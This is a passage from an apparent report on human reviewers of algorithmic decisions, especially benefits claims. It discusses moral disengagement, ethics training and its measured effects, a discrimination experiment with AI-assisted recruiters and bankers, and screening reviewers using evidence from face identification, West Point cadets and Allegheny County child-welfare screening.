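Several of Bandura's mechanisms fit a reviewer's work. In displacement of responsibility, people attribute their actions to an authority, as when an officer says that the system flagged the claim. People can also disregard the consequences, which is easy when they never meet the claimant. They can use language that hides who did what, as when they write "Your claim has been refused" without naming who refused it.

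Diffusion of responsibility is particularly likely in a large agency. A policy team writes the rule, a developer builds the model, an analyst sets the threshold for a flag, a reviewer confirms it and a clerk sends the letter. Bandura observes that when a job is divided like this, each task seems harmless and people attend to its details instead of its purpose. The analyst may see the task as changing a number from 0.7 to 0.6, and the clerk may see it as posting a letter. Cummings therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. Her suggestion counts against adding a second reviewer, since each reviewer may rely on the other. However, she says that researchers know little about how groups share responsibility when they work through a computer.

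Psychologists have tested parts of this account, mostly outside computerised review. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70% refused when they could see the victim, and 35% when the victim was somewhere remote. Bandura cites experiments in which people behaved more cruelly when they shared responsibility with a group, or when the experimenter gave aggression a harmless name. He also cites a 1970 study by Tilker, which found that even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who couldn't see the harm they were doing. Although reading a benefits file is very different from giving electric shocks, Tilker's finding is a good reason to include both noticing the harm and accepting responsibility in the definition of moral awareness.

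The evidence about computers is thinner. Cummings cites interviews in which 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors, but the interviews don't show how the students would have acted. She also describes a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which participants who had to justify their performance showed less automation bias. In *Check the box!*, reading that they were responsible did not make participants check more. Expecting to explain a decision to someone may work better than reading that you are responsible for it. Both experiments measured performance, so neither shows whether participants thought more about the people affected. Cummings gives no experimental test of the moral buffer itself.

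### Four difficult cases

Suppose an officer knows that a claimant will probably lose her flat if he refuses her claim, accepts that the decision is his, and refuses anyway to meet a target. He has moral awareness but not the motivation to act on it, so he would learn nothing new from a course on the effects of refusals. Something similar may have happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to TechDispatch, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. It is unclear whether they saw the harm and went along with it or gradually stopped seeing it. The agency needed to change its targets in either case, but only staff who had stopped seeing the harm would also have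 needed help to notice it again.

Another officer cares deeply about claimants but takes a risk score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of fraud. She may agonise over a refusal and still refuse an honest person. If she approves everyone out of sympathy, she has become more willing to reject flags but no better at telling which flags are wrong. Her concern does give her a reason to ask what the score means. If the agency can't or won't tell her, she isn't in a position to understand the system and fails the technical part of the tracing condition through no fault of her own.

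A system can apply a rule correctly and still treat people unjustly. For example, a rule might stop a benefit after 28 days away from home, with no exception for people in hospital. If the system applies it perfectly, an officer who accepts every output makes no mistakes. Chiodo and colleagues list unreasonable laws among the external causes of failure in human review, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. The officer usually has no authority to ignore the rule. But if she notices that it is unjust to a cancer patient, she can look for a hardship payment, tell the patient how to appeal, and report the problem to those who can change the rule. An officer without moral awareness would be just as accurate but would do none of this. TechDispatch warns of a worse situation, in which the reviewer and the system agree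 on an unfair result, such as pay that favours the company's profits at the workers' expense.

Other harms are too spread out for any single reviewer to see. Suppose that people who care for a relative make up 5% of honest claimants but 15% of those wrongly flagged. Carers are then more than three times as likely as other honest claimants to be wrongly flagged. An officer who checks 20 flags a week will see about 15 wrong ones, of which about two will concern carers, compared with about one if carers were wrongly flagged at the same rate as everyone else. Even an attentive officer would not notice this difference from the files. Someone has to combine the results of thousands of cases, as DWP did when it found that its model flagged some age groups too often. The analyst who does this also needs moral awareness, to recognise that a variation in a table is a harm to carers. Reviewers can help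 by recording who was wrongly flagged and why.

### Attention to the person and equal treatment

Reviewers who think about the people in their files may start to favour those they sympathise with. They may give the benefit of the doubt to a claimant who writes a moving letter, but not to one who has the same evidence and spells poorly. They may also find it easier to imagine the troubles of people who resemble them. General rules exist partly to prevent such favouritism, and an agency might reasonably prefer reviewers who apply them without considering the person involved.

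Moral awareness doesn't require sympathy, however, and noticing what is at stake for the letter-writer should remind an officer that the same is at stake for the other claimant. But noticing can still lead officers to make exceptions. Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, in *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, suggest how to keep exceptions under control. They see general rules as protection against arbitrary judgement, but recognise that following a rule rigidly can sometimes do harm. In their view, people may then depart from the rule only if they can justify this by values the group has already agreed on, and should also ask whether they would accept the same solution as a rule for everyone.

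Suppose the agency's rule is to refuse anyone with an undeclared second address, but an officer wants to pay a claimant who has been staying with her sick father. The officer can defend the reason "She is caring for a relative", and colleagues can follow it, because it applies to every carer, unlike "Her letter upset me". If the first reason keeps recurring, the agency should add an exception to the rule, so that carers no longer depend on finding a thoughtful officer. Attention to individuals can make decisions more consistent in the long run.

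This reply works only if officers share their reasons. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that groups may start from the same facts and reach different rules. That is tolerable when two hospitals discuss how to deliver a diagnosis, but not when two claimants in the same position apply to the same agency. Officers would need a common record of accepted exceptions, and a colleague would need to check that most exceptions don't go to the claimants who write the best letters.

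## Teaching moral awareness and measuring its effect

Officers who have to agree on which exceptions to accept need practice in arguing about them. Scantamburlo and colleagues propose three "moral exercises" for this purpose, designed for anyone who builds, runs or oversees a decision-making system. Coworkers do them in small groups. The exercises are meant to change how people approach a decision, and Scantamburlo and colleagues don't claim that they make anyone better at spotting a wrong output.

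### Three exercises on one wrong flag

Suppose a woman with two children asks for an advance on her benefit. The model flags the request because she opened her bank account last week and shares her address with eleven other claimants. She has left a violent partner, her old account was a joint one, and the address is a refuge. She explains this in a note but attaches no proof.

In the first exercise, each officer thinks alone about what the review should protect and what harm it could do, and then the group compares answers and agrees on shared values and possible harms. The officers might agree on getting money quickly to people who need it, protecting public funds and treating similar claimants alike. The harms might include a fraudster using the refuge's address, a family without food, and a woman who goes back to her partner because she can't afford to stay away. That last harm appears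 nowhere on the form, so an officer who saw only a suspicious address learns about it from the exercise.

Scantamburlo and colleagues report that such discussions often end in unanimity, although the exercise leaves room for disagreement. Unanimity isn't always a good sign, since junior officers may adopt their team leader's view. Having everyone write down their answers before the discussion would make it easier to notice when this happens.

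The second exercise tests a decision as a general rule. The group chooses what to do about the claim, then asks whether the choice would still fit its values if everyone did the same in every similar case. One officer wants to pay the woman on the strength of her note. The general rule would then be "Pay anyone who says they live in a refuge", which any fraudster could exploit. Another wants to refuse until she proves her address, but that rule would leave every new arrival at a refuge without money. The group settles on a narrower rule, "Pay if a support worker at the refuge confirms by phone that the claimant lives there".

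In Scantamburlo and colleagues' medical example, a group of doctors likewise starts with the rule that they should tell a patient when a diagnosis comes from an AI, and ends with the rule that they should do so only if the doctor fully agrees with the diagnosis. But some patients would most want to know about the AI when their doctor has doubts. The exercise can evidently produce a rule that satisfies the group without being a good one.

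In the third exercise, the group examines a case in which its rule would do harm. An officer phones the refuge, which won't say who lives there because violent partners also phone to ask. If the officers apply the rule strictly, they will refuse the woman because of a precaution that protects her. The group consults people with other points of view, such as the refuge's staff and a fraud investigator, and considers the particulars of her situation.

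The group may find a solution within the rule, such as having the support worker call the agency back with the woman's consent. If that would take too long, it may make an exception and accept a police reference number instead, provided it can justify this by the values it agreed on in the first exercise. Because other residents will meet the same obstacle, the group should also return to the second exercise and rewrite the rule. In the medical version, the doctors might realise that their rule about disclosing diagnoses had overlooked patients with Alzheimer's disease.

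Scantamburlo and colleagues report no controlled test of the exercises with reviewers. They mention earlier uses in social services and criminal justice, and leave assessing fuller versions for AI projects to future work. An agency can't spend an hour on every flag, so the exercises would have to give officers something they can later use on their own. The rewritten rule is the most certain benefit. The officers may also start asking what a form leaves out, but someone would have to test whether they do.

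### Other ways of teaching it

Discussing past cases is a more familiar method, meant to help officers recognise a moral problem when they next meet one. *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, a review of research on bioethics teaching, found courses that used clinical cases, short written scenarios, simulations and acted-out cases. The main danger is hindsight, because the harm seems obvious if officers already know that a claimant was honest and lost her flat. The trainer should withhold the ending until the officers have decided, and include some cases in which the claimant really was committing fraud.

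Trainers can also invite speakers whose claims the agency refused. This is meant to reduce the distance that a screen creates, which Cummings saw as a reason people feel less responsible for harm. TechDispatch recommends giving affected people a say in the design of these systems, partly because it could motivate reviewers. A single speaker with a memorable story may lead officers to look out for people like her and overlook others, so inviting several people with different circumstances would be better.

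Few officers learn what happens after they close a file. A trainer could have them follow some of their own refusals for two months to find out whether the claimant appealed, fell behind on rent or got the money elsewhere. This is meant to counter the tendency to disregard consequences. It would also correct a bias in the feedback officers normally get. Fraud among the claims they paid may come to light later, but a wrongful refusal often doesn't, so officers learn more about the danger of paying than of refusing.

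Requiring written reasons is meant to make officers treat a decision as their own. The agency should require them for both payments and refusals, so that neither choice takes more paperwork than the other. Addressing the reasons to the claimant could also help, because "I refused your request because…" identifies the officer as the person who decided. In the flight-simulator experiment that Cummings described, participants who expected to justify their performance showed less automation bias. But an officer can also decide first and then write whatever sounds convincing.

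### What evaluations of ethics courses have measured

Researchers have evaluated many ethics courses, mostly for students, scientists and health professionals. To combine results from different tests, a meta-analysis converts each result to an effect size. This is usually the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than 58% of untrained people when the effect is small and 69% when it is medium, compared with 50% when there is no effect.

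Two meta-analyses from 2009 found that ethics instruction had small to moderate effects on average. Antes, Murphy and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses in the sciences in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, and Waples, Antes and colleagues combined 25 evaluations of business ethics courses in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* similarly describes the impact of most programmes as modest at best, but notes that recent reviews suggest they are improving. In *How Do We Know What Works?*, Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues report that meta-analyses find an overall benefit but considerable variation between programmes. A deployer therefore can't assume that its own course has the average effect.

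These benefits are mostly improvements in what people know, believe or can do in an exercise. *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* covers 27 articles, 16 of which studied the effects of training. Most of those 16 reported gains in knowledge, attitudes, values or competencies, but these outcomes don't measure how people decide at work.

A rough calculation shows that a course could improve behaviour at work much less than it improves test scores. Suppose a course raises scores for moral judgement by 0.5 standard deviations. Jordan estimates that moral judgement explains 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.32 and 0.39. Even if this correlation arose entirely because judgement affects behaviour, behaviour would improve by only 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations. A medium effect on the test would therefore become less than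 a small one at work. The calculation covers only judgement, so training in noticing harm might do better or worse.

Some of the evidence also comes from weakly designed studies. Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, accepted both controlled studies and studies that only tested the same people before and after a course. People may improve on a second test because they remember the first, or because the course showed them which answers the trainer prefers.

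Ethics training can do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its main hypothesis, and the intervention seemed to encourage participants to rationalise what they did. Earlier research on such training had mixed results, and in some settings the training had made people overconfident about handling ethical problems. An officer who has completed a course may likewise take this as proof of being a moral person and examine the next refusal less carefully.

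*Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) may be the trial whose participants were most like reviewers of algorithmic decisions. They included current and prospective members of research-ethics committees, who judge other people's proposals. Everyone attended two two-day seminars, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two online programmes. This is a sound way to compare two teaching methods, but without an untrained group the trial can't show what the seminars themselves achieved.

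A deployer could get better evidence of the training's effect by training its officers in two waves and choosing the first wave at random. For a few months, the officers still waiting would be a control group. The deployer could then compare how often officers in each group phone a claimant before refusing a claim, explain how to appeal, or look for another payment the claimant could get. Morally aware officers should do these things more often, and the comparison would use their behavior at work rather than their answers on a test. The deployer would also need to check whether trained officers had merely become more lenient.

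### An experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers

The research on ethics courses does not cover decisions made with software. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, studied professionals who made decisions with help from an AI that they knew might discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and give further technical details in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

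The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To measure how productive each would be as an employee, they had the applicants add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure how reliable each would be as a borrower, they lent each applicant a small sum, tripled it and let the applicant decide how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models, which used neither gender nor nationality, were less accurate, at 84.5% compared with about 91.5%.

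Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen solved more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade, so users of the generic AI could see when an applicant had lost marks for being a woman.

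The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. The fair AI removed this difference, and according to the conference paper, the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report are less clear, and suggest that this reversal happened mainly among male professionals. The generic AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

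Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose them more often. This link was about as strong with either AI as without one. A fair AI therefore did not stop people from acting on their own biases, but it also did not help them discriminate more effectively, as some researchers had feared it would.

Users' fairness ratings afterwards didn't differ between the generic AI and the fair one. How much the professionals said they had relied on the AI also didn't predict how often they had followed it.

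The finding that professionals put company interests before fairness comes from a different part of the study, in which Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and held workshops with seven of them. The interviewees generally saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The researchers deliberately gave no figures for how common each view was, and 13 volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals.

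### What the experiment implies for training

None of the professionals received training, so the experiment can't show whether a course would have helped. It does suggest that a course needs to do more than inform people of the risk. The professionals who used the generic AI had read that it could lead them to discriminate and saw it mark women down, but they were no less likely to follow it than users of the fair AI were to follow theirs.

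Why it made no difference is less clear, and the right remedy depends on the reason. Their fairness ratings suggest that many did not see the discrimination as a moral problem, which is a failure of moral awareness. The interviews suggest that some noticed it but thought the company's interests came first. The European Commission's description of the project similarly distinguishes well-intentioned people who need help from badly intentioned ones whose use of AI needs restricting. Someone who follows a discriminatory company policy out of loyalty doesn't clearly belong to either group. A course on discrimination would have little effect on such a person unless managers also made clear that fairness takes priority.

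A course could have recruiters practise imagining, after they choose an applicant, that the man was a woman or the German an Italian, and asking whether they would still make the same choice. The professionals apparently did not make this check. It resembles testing a decision as a general rule, but takes only a few seconds. It can also catch a recruiter's own bias, which matters because the professionals' preferences influenced their choices even when the AI ignored gender and nationality.

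The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and conclude that organisations should reinforce fairness norms through training. These recommendations are reasonable, but they come from the interviews and workshops and the researchers' interpretation of the experiment. The stakes in the experiment were also unusual, because the applicants were strangers who stood to gain a few euros and the professionals' pay depended on performance alone. Real recruiters might take discrimination more seriously, or less seriously if their employer rewards them in the same way.

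### Whose values the course should teach

Any course on fairness has to adopt a definition of fairness. In the JRC experiment, "fair" meant that the AI did not use gender or nationality. The researchers first tried software that adjusts data and models to reduce bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together. Their fair AI still used income, so it could have disadvantaged women indirectly if the women in its data earned less. People who think fairness requires choosing men and women at similar rates might call this AI unfair, and those who care only about accurate predictions might object to leaving out useful information.

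The disagreement can also arise between organisations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a deployer's reviewer is bound by the provider's interpretation of fairness in a case such as hiring. The Act requires human oversight to protect fundamental rights, which goes beyond confirming that a system is as accurate as its provider promised. Reviewers who learned about fairness only from the provider's manual could check whether the system met the provider's standard, but not whether that standard was acceptable.

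In the moral exercises, the group works out its own values, so the employer doesn't dictate them. But the group consists of colleagues, and the people affected by their decisions don't take part. A team that has spent years looking for fraud could sincerely agree that protecting public funds matters most. Inviting claimants or their representatives would make this less likely. The law also limits what a group may agree to. For example, officers can't vote to give less weight to discrimination because checking for it slows them down.

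A course can avoid some of these disputes by focusing on what happens to people. Officers who disagree about how generous benefits should be can still agree that a refusal may leave a family without food. But if every example involved an honest claimant, officers would learn that refusing is the dangerous choice, so the mix of examples should reflect how much weight the agency gives to wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

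### Whether an employer may train conscience

Levitina (2024) argues that organisations should have criteria for the moral character, as well as the competence and knowledge, of people who intervene in automated decisions. Many employees would find this intrusive. An employer can reasonably tell them how to handle a claim, but their moral beliefs are their own, and someone who needs the job isn't free to reject the employer's moral views.

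One answer is that employers influence conscience whether or not they offer a course. The JRC's interviewees had adopted their companies' priorities, and most knew of no organised effort by their employer to prevent discrimination. An officer who hears about the backlog every morning but never about the families who were refused is receiving a kind of moral education. A course that discusses those families would at least make that education less one-sided.

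The more serious danger is that an employer would teach ethics in a way that serves its own interests. A bank's ethics course could teach staff that loyalty to the bank is the highest form of responsibility. Even a well-meant course can end up testing whether employees say the right things, especially if they must pass it to keep their jobs. They would then learn to hide their doubts, and the employer would know less about their intentions than before.

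An employer can avoid much of this by asking only for what the work requires. It may expect officers to find out how a refusal would affect a claimant, explain their decisions and apply the same standard to everyone, all of which it can observe without asking what they believe. It should also accept that officers who take the course seriously may object to one of the employer's rules. Punishing them for objecting would show other officers that the employer never wanted their moral judgement.

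### Reviewers who see harm they can't prevent

Moral training can also hurt the people who receive it. When a rule requires a refusal, an officer who has learned to notice what refusals do to families carries a burden that a less aware colleague doesn't. Health care researchers use the term "moral distress" for knowing what would be right but being unable to do it.

TechDispatch describes social-media content moderators, who review posts that an automated system has flagged. They see graphic violence and child abuse, often have only seconds to decide, and often get no counselling or mental-health support. TechDispatch warns that these conditions endanger their well-being and make their moderation less effective. Most reviewers read forms and never see such images, so their distress is probably milder and has a different cause, but it could affect their work in a similar way. Officers who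 can't bear to keep noticing harm may protect themselves by becoming numb to it, as the recall coordinator at Ford did, or they may leave, and the agency would lose the people for whom its course had worked best.

Before the training starts, the agency should give officers a way to act on the harm they notice. Teaching them to feel less would defeat the purpose of the course. In the case of the woman at the refuge, officers might have the authority to make a small emergency payment, or a senior colleague who can approve an exception the same day. Officers who report an unjust rule should hear the outcome, even if the rule will stay. If the agency can't offer any of this, moral training may do little for claimants and make the job harder for the officers who care most.

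## Screening reviewers before they are assigned

If a course doesn't make reviewers better at spotting errors, the deployer can look for people who are already good at it. Before assigning anyone, it can check candidates' knowledge, skill at the task, experience of the subject, disposition (the attitudes and values they bring to the role) and conflicts of interest. Each needs a different kind of check, because a candidate can explain risk scores perfectly in a written test and still confirm every wrong flag.

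| What to check | Instrument | Example for a benefits officer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Written test | What share of flags are wrong | Candidates may know the answer and not use it |
| Skill | Work sample with planted errors | Judging 30 flagged files | Takes effort to build, and candidates may pass on the answers |
| Subject experience | Credentials and work history | Two years of deciding claims by hand | Long service doesn't guarantee accuracy |
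| Disposition | Attitude scale | Agreeing or disagreeing that "computers are usually right" | Candidates can guess which answer the employer wants |
| Conflicts of interest | Signed declaration | Shares in the company that supplies the software | Reveals only what candidates know and admit |

In a work sample, candidates do a piece of the actual job. The benefits agency could use the same mix as in its practice cases, eight fraudulent files and 22 honest ones. It should score discernment, not just correct answers, because a candidate who rejected every flag would get 22 out of 30 while missing all the fraud.

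A declaration can't reveal a conflict that the deployer itself creates, for example by paying officers according to how many files they close.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) distinguishes checklists, which cover items such as whether the reviewer has received adequate training, from empirical tests of whether reviewers detect bad outputs. Checklists are cheap and will tempt many deployers, but ineffective oversight can pass them. Empirical tests are expensive, and their results may not carry over from one setting to another. A work sample made from the agency's own files is a small empirical test that largely avoids the problem of carrying results over.

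### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if the same person would get a similar score on another version of it. Short tests are unreliable because luck affects the score too much. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, and in the long run a strong candidate judges 80% of files correctly and a weak one 60%. On a test of ten files, the weak candidate has a 38% chance of passing and the strong one a 12% chance of failing. With 40 files, these chances fall to about 13% and 4%.

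A test is valid for a job if its scores predict how well people do that job. Employers usually express validity as a correlation, where 0 means the scores predict nothing and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. An unreliable test can't be very valid, because the correlation an employer observes is the correlation between the underlying skill and performance, multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If the skill has a correlation of 0.6 with performance and the test's reliability is 0.5, the test's validity is 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.42. If the employer also measures performance imperfectly, the result is multiplied by the square root of that measure's reliability too.

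A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. An attitude scale might give the same person the same score for scepticism about AI every year, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment, sceptics caught more errors and also rejected more correct values. A deployer that selected for scepticism would probably get reviewers who reject more outputs without being better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones.

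### How much a selection test can gain

The average improvement from selection is the test's validity multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the chosen candidates scored. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of candidates score on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth score 1.75 above it.

| Correlation between test and performance | Gain from choosing the top half | Gain from choosing the top tenth | Share of the top half who perform below average |
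|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 30% |

(Gains are in standard deviations of job performance.)

Suppose candidates would overturn 60% of wrong flags on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Choosing the half who score highest on a screening test would raise the average to 63.6% if the test has a validity of 0.3 and to 66% if it has a validity of 0.5. In the example with 490 wrong flags, the agency would pay about 18 more honest claimants with the first test and 29 more with the second.

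These gains are worth having, but even with the better test, a third of the chosen group would still perform below average. With a validity of 0.3, 40% of the candidates in the bottom half would have performed above average, so a low score is weak grounds for telling someone they can't do the job. Choosing only the top tenth more than doubles the gain, but the agency would need 200 candidates instead of 40 to fill 20 posts.

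### Selection and training in face identification

Researchers have studied the selection and training of people who check faces. When someone applies for a passport, face recognition software can search existing photographs for people who look like the applicant. A staff member then decides whether any of the proposed matches is the applicant under another name.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) simulated this task with real Australian passport photographs. Each participant saw 180 applicants, each with eight photographs that the software had proposed, and half of these sets included the applicant. The 24 passport officers who did such checks daily got 48.1% right, about the same as 48 untrained people (47.6%). Anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who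 investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1%. They were not significantly more or less inclined than the others to declare a match, so they seem to have been better at telling faces apart.

Among the passport staff, accuracy ranged from 20% to 85% and was unrelated to years of employment. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had reported similar variation among officers who compared photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs, but some were very accurate, and neither length of experience nor training explained the differences.

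It is unclear why the examiners did so much better. The passport office had no formal selection process at the time, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. The examiners had also received more training, and they may have learned from feedback and from discussing cases with colleagues.

A certificate from a short course in facial image comparison is poor evidence of skill, although Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) note that many organisations accept attendance as proof of competence. Their paper, *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, evaluated four courses that agencies use to qualify staff for this work. Two online courses, each about an hour long, made no measurable difference to the performance of 60 students. A half-day course made none to that of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, yet 93% of them believed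 they had improved. A three-day course for police staff brought small improvements on some tests but not others. According to *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, such training typically lasts between an hour and five days, and most of it isn't informed by research.

*Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) tested 114 students twice, a week apart, to measure what selection alone can achieve. In the first session, the students took two standard tests, one of matching pairs of photographs and one of remembering faces. They also did a simulation of the passport task and rated their own ability to recognise faces. In the second, they repeated the simulation with new faces.

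Accuracy in the first simulation best predicted accuracy in the second session, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.46 for the matching test and 0.41 for the memory test. The matching test is very reliable (0.91 on a measure of how consistently its items agree), so its moderate validity must have other causes. It was too easy to distinguish among the best students, and it used photographs taken on the same day, while the passport photographs of the same person were taken almost ten years apart on average. A standard test could have the same problem, so a deployer should prefer a work sample that closely resembles the job.

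The students' ratings of their own ability predicted accuracy about as well as the memory test did. Job applicants, unlike the students, would have a reason to exaggerate.

Students who scored at least one standard deviation above average in the first session got 77.9% right in the second, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. Most of the improvement came from a drop in false matches, from 20.8% to 13.1%. The share of true matches found rose only from 74.5% to 78.1%. Balsdon and colleagues call the benefit "surprisingly modest", and many of the selected students still performed below average.

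Combining several people's judgements helped more. Balsdon and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a true match gets a higher rating than a false one. Accuracy rose from 87% for one unselected student to 94% for the average rating of three, and to 96% for three selected students. An average takes account of how sure each person is, unlike a rule that two reviewers must both confirm a match. Averaging three ratings triples the work, however, and requires people to rate each case independently.

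For staff who compare faces, a half-day work sample therefore looks like a better use of time than a half-day course. The comparison is loose because the studies used different people and tests, and it may not apply to other reviewers. The ability to match faces seems to be fairly stable and hard to teach, whereas an agency can teach an officer the rule on second addresses in a few minutes. For work that depends on such rules, it makes more sense to train all the candidates first and then select those who can apply what they learned.

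### Why West Point cadets resisted bad advice

When a group has gone through both selection and training, it is difficult to separate their effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

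In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, their model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The two groups rejected right advice about equally often (in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials), so the cadets don't seem to have resisted wrong advice simply by distrusting all advice.

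Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and lessons on AI made the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets did pay attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, which a good course would teach. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that it had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The information about testing made almost no difference to the public.

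Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. West Point chooses its students, the students choose a military career, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey. In the practice rounds, before any advice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People who can do the task themselves need advice less. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are too few to measure skill reliably, so the adjustment probably didn't fully account for the difference in skill.

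The model also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets scored much higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, but the index didn't predict who followed wrong advice. General training in making decisions might still have helped. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. They argue that this matters little because the aircraft task was the same. However, people's experience of wrong answers from AI had changed by then.

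A better comparison would test cadets when they arrive and again after the relevant courses, alongside applicants who narrowly missed a place. Likewise, if a deployer's reviewers outperform other staff, it can't tell whether to copy the course or the recruitment process unless it tested the reviewers before their training.

### Experience of deciding without the system

The studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggest that subject expertise protects reviewers from automation bias when it matches the task. But two of the studies found automation bias in people with domain expertise, such as medical students, when the task was unlike their work. In one, participants labelled medical articles by topic. A medical degree therefore doesn't show that someone can check every medical system.

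The survey suggests incentives as an explanation, because people put less effort into tasks that don't affect them. Experts doing their own jobs care about the result and also know more, so these studies can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. This matters for screening because a credential can show that someone once had the knowledge, but not that they will care about this task.

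In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, experienced staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the children. For the highest-risk cases, the system labels investigation as mandatory, although staff can still decide against it if a supervisor agrees. A software fault sometimes produced wrong scores, which made it possible to study how staff responded to them. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) did this by recalculating what each score should have been.

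Staff investigated 66% of all the cases with a "mandatory" label and 57% of those in which the label was a mistake. In other words, they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, compared with 34% of all such labels. This is some discernment, but they still followed most of the mistaken labels. (The correct score was also only an estimate, so a mistaken label doesn't mean that the child was safe.)

The staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. When social workers visited the families, they accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the rest. The staff had evidently recognised many families who needed help.

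De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Staff could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records, which often held the correct information that the faulty software had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers didn't test whether this experience helped, but they ask whether people hired later would do as well. Comparing staff who started before and after August 2016 would have helped answer this.

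This is compatible with the finding that experienced passport officers were no better than students, because years in a job are useful only if people learn from them. A passport officer who misses a fraudulent application probably never finds out, and such applications are rare (one in 400, by one estimate that White and colleagues cite). An agency should therefore ask candidates whether they have made the same kind of decisions without the software and found out how those decisions turned out, rather than how many years they have worked.

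Fewer candidates will have this experience over time, which is the problem Bainbridge saw in process plants. An agency could give new officers the experience by having them decide some claims under supervision, without seeing any flags, before they review the system's outputs.

### Whether a test can find moral awareness

Tests of moral sensitivity usually describe a situation without pointing out the moral issue, then score what people notice. In the best-known test for dental students, students listen to a conversation between a dentist and a patient and respond as the dentist. Such open answers are hard to score, as disagreements between raters in the study of 385 dental students showed. If two raters can't agree on a candidate, the score is too unreliable to use in hiring.

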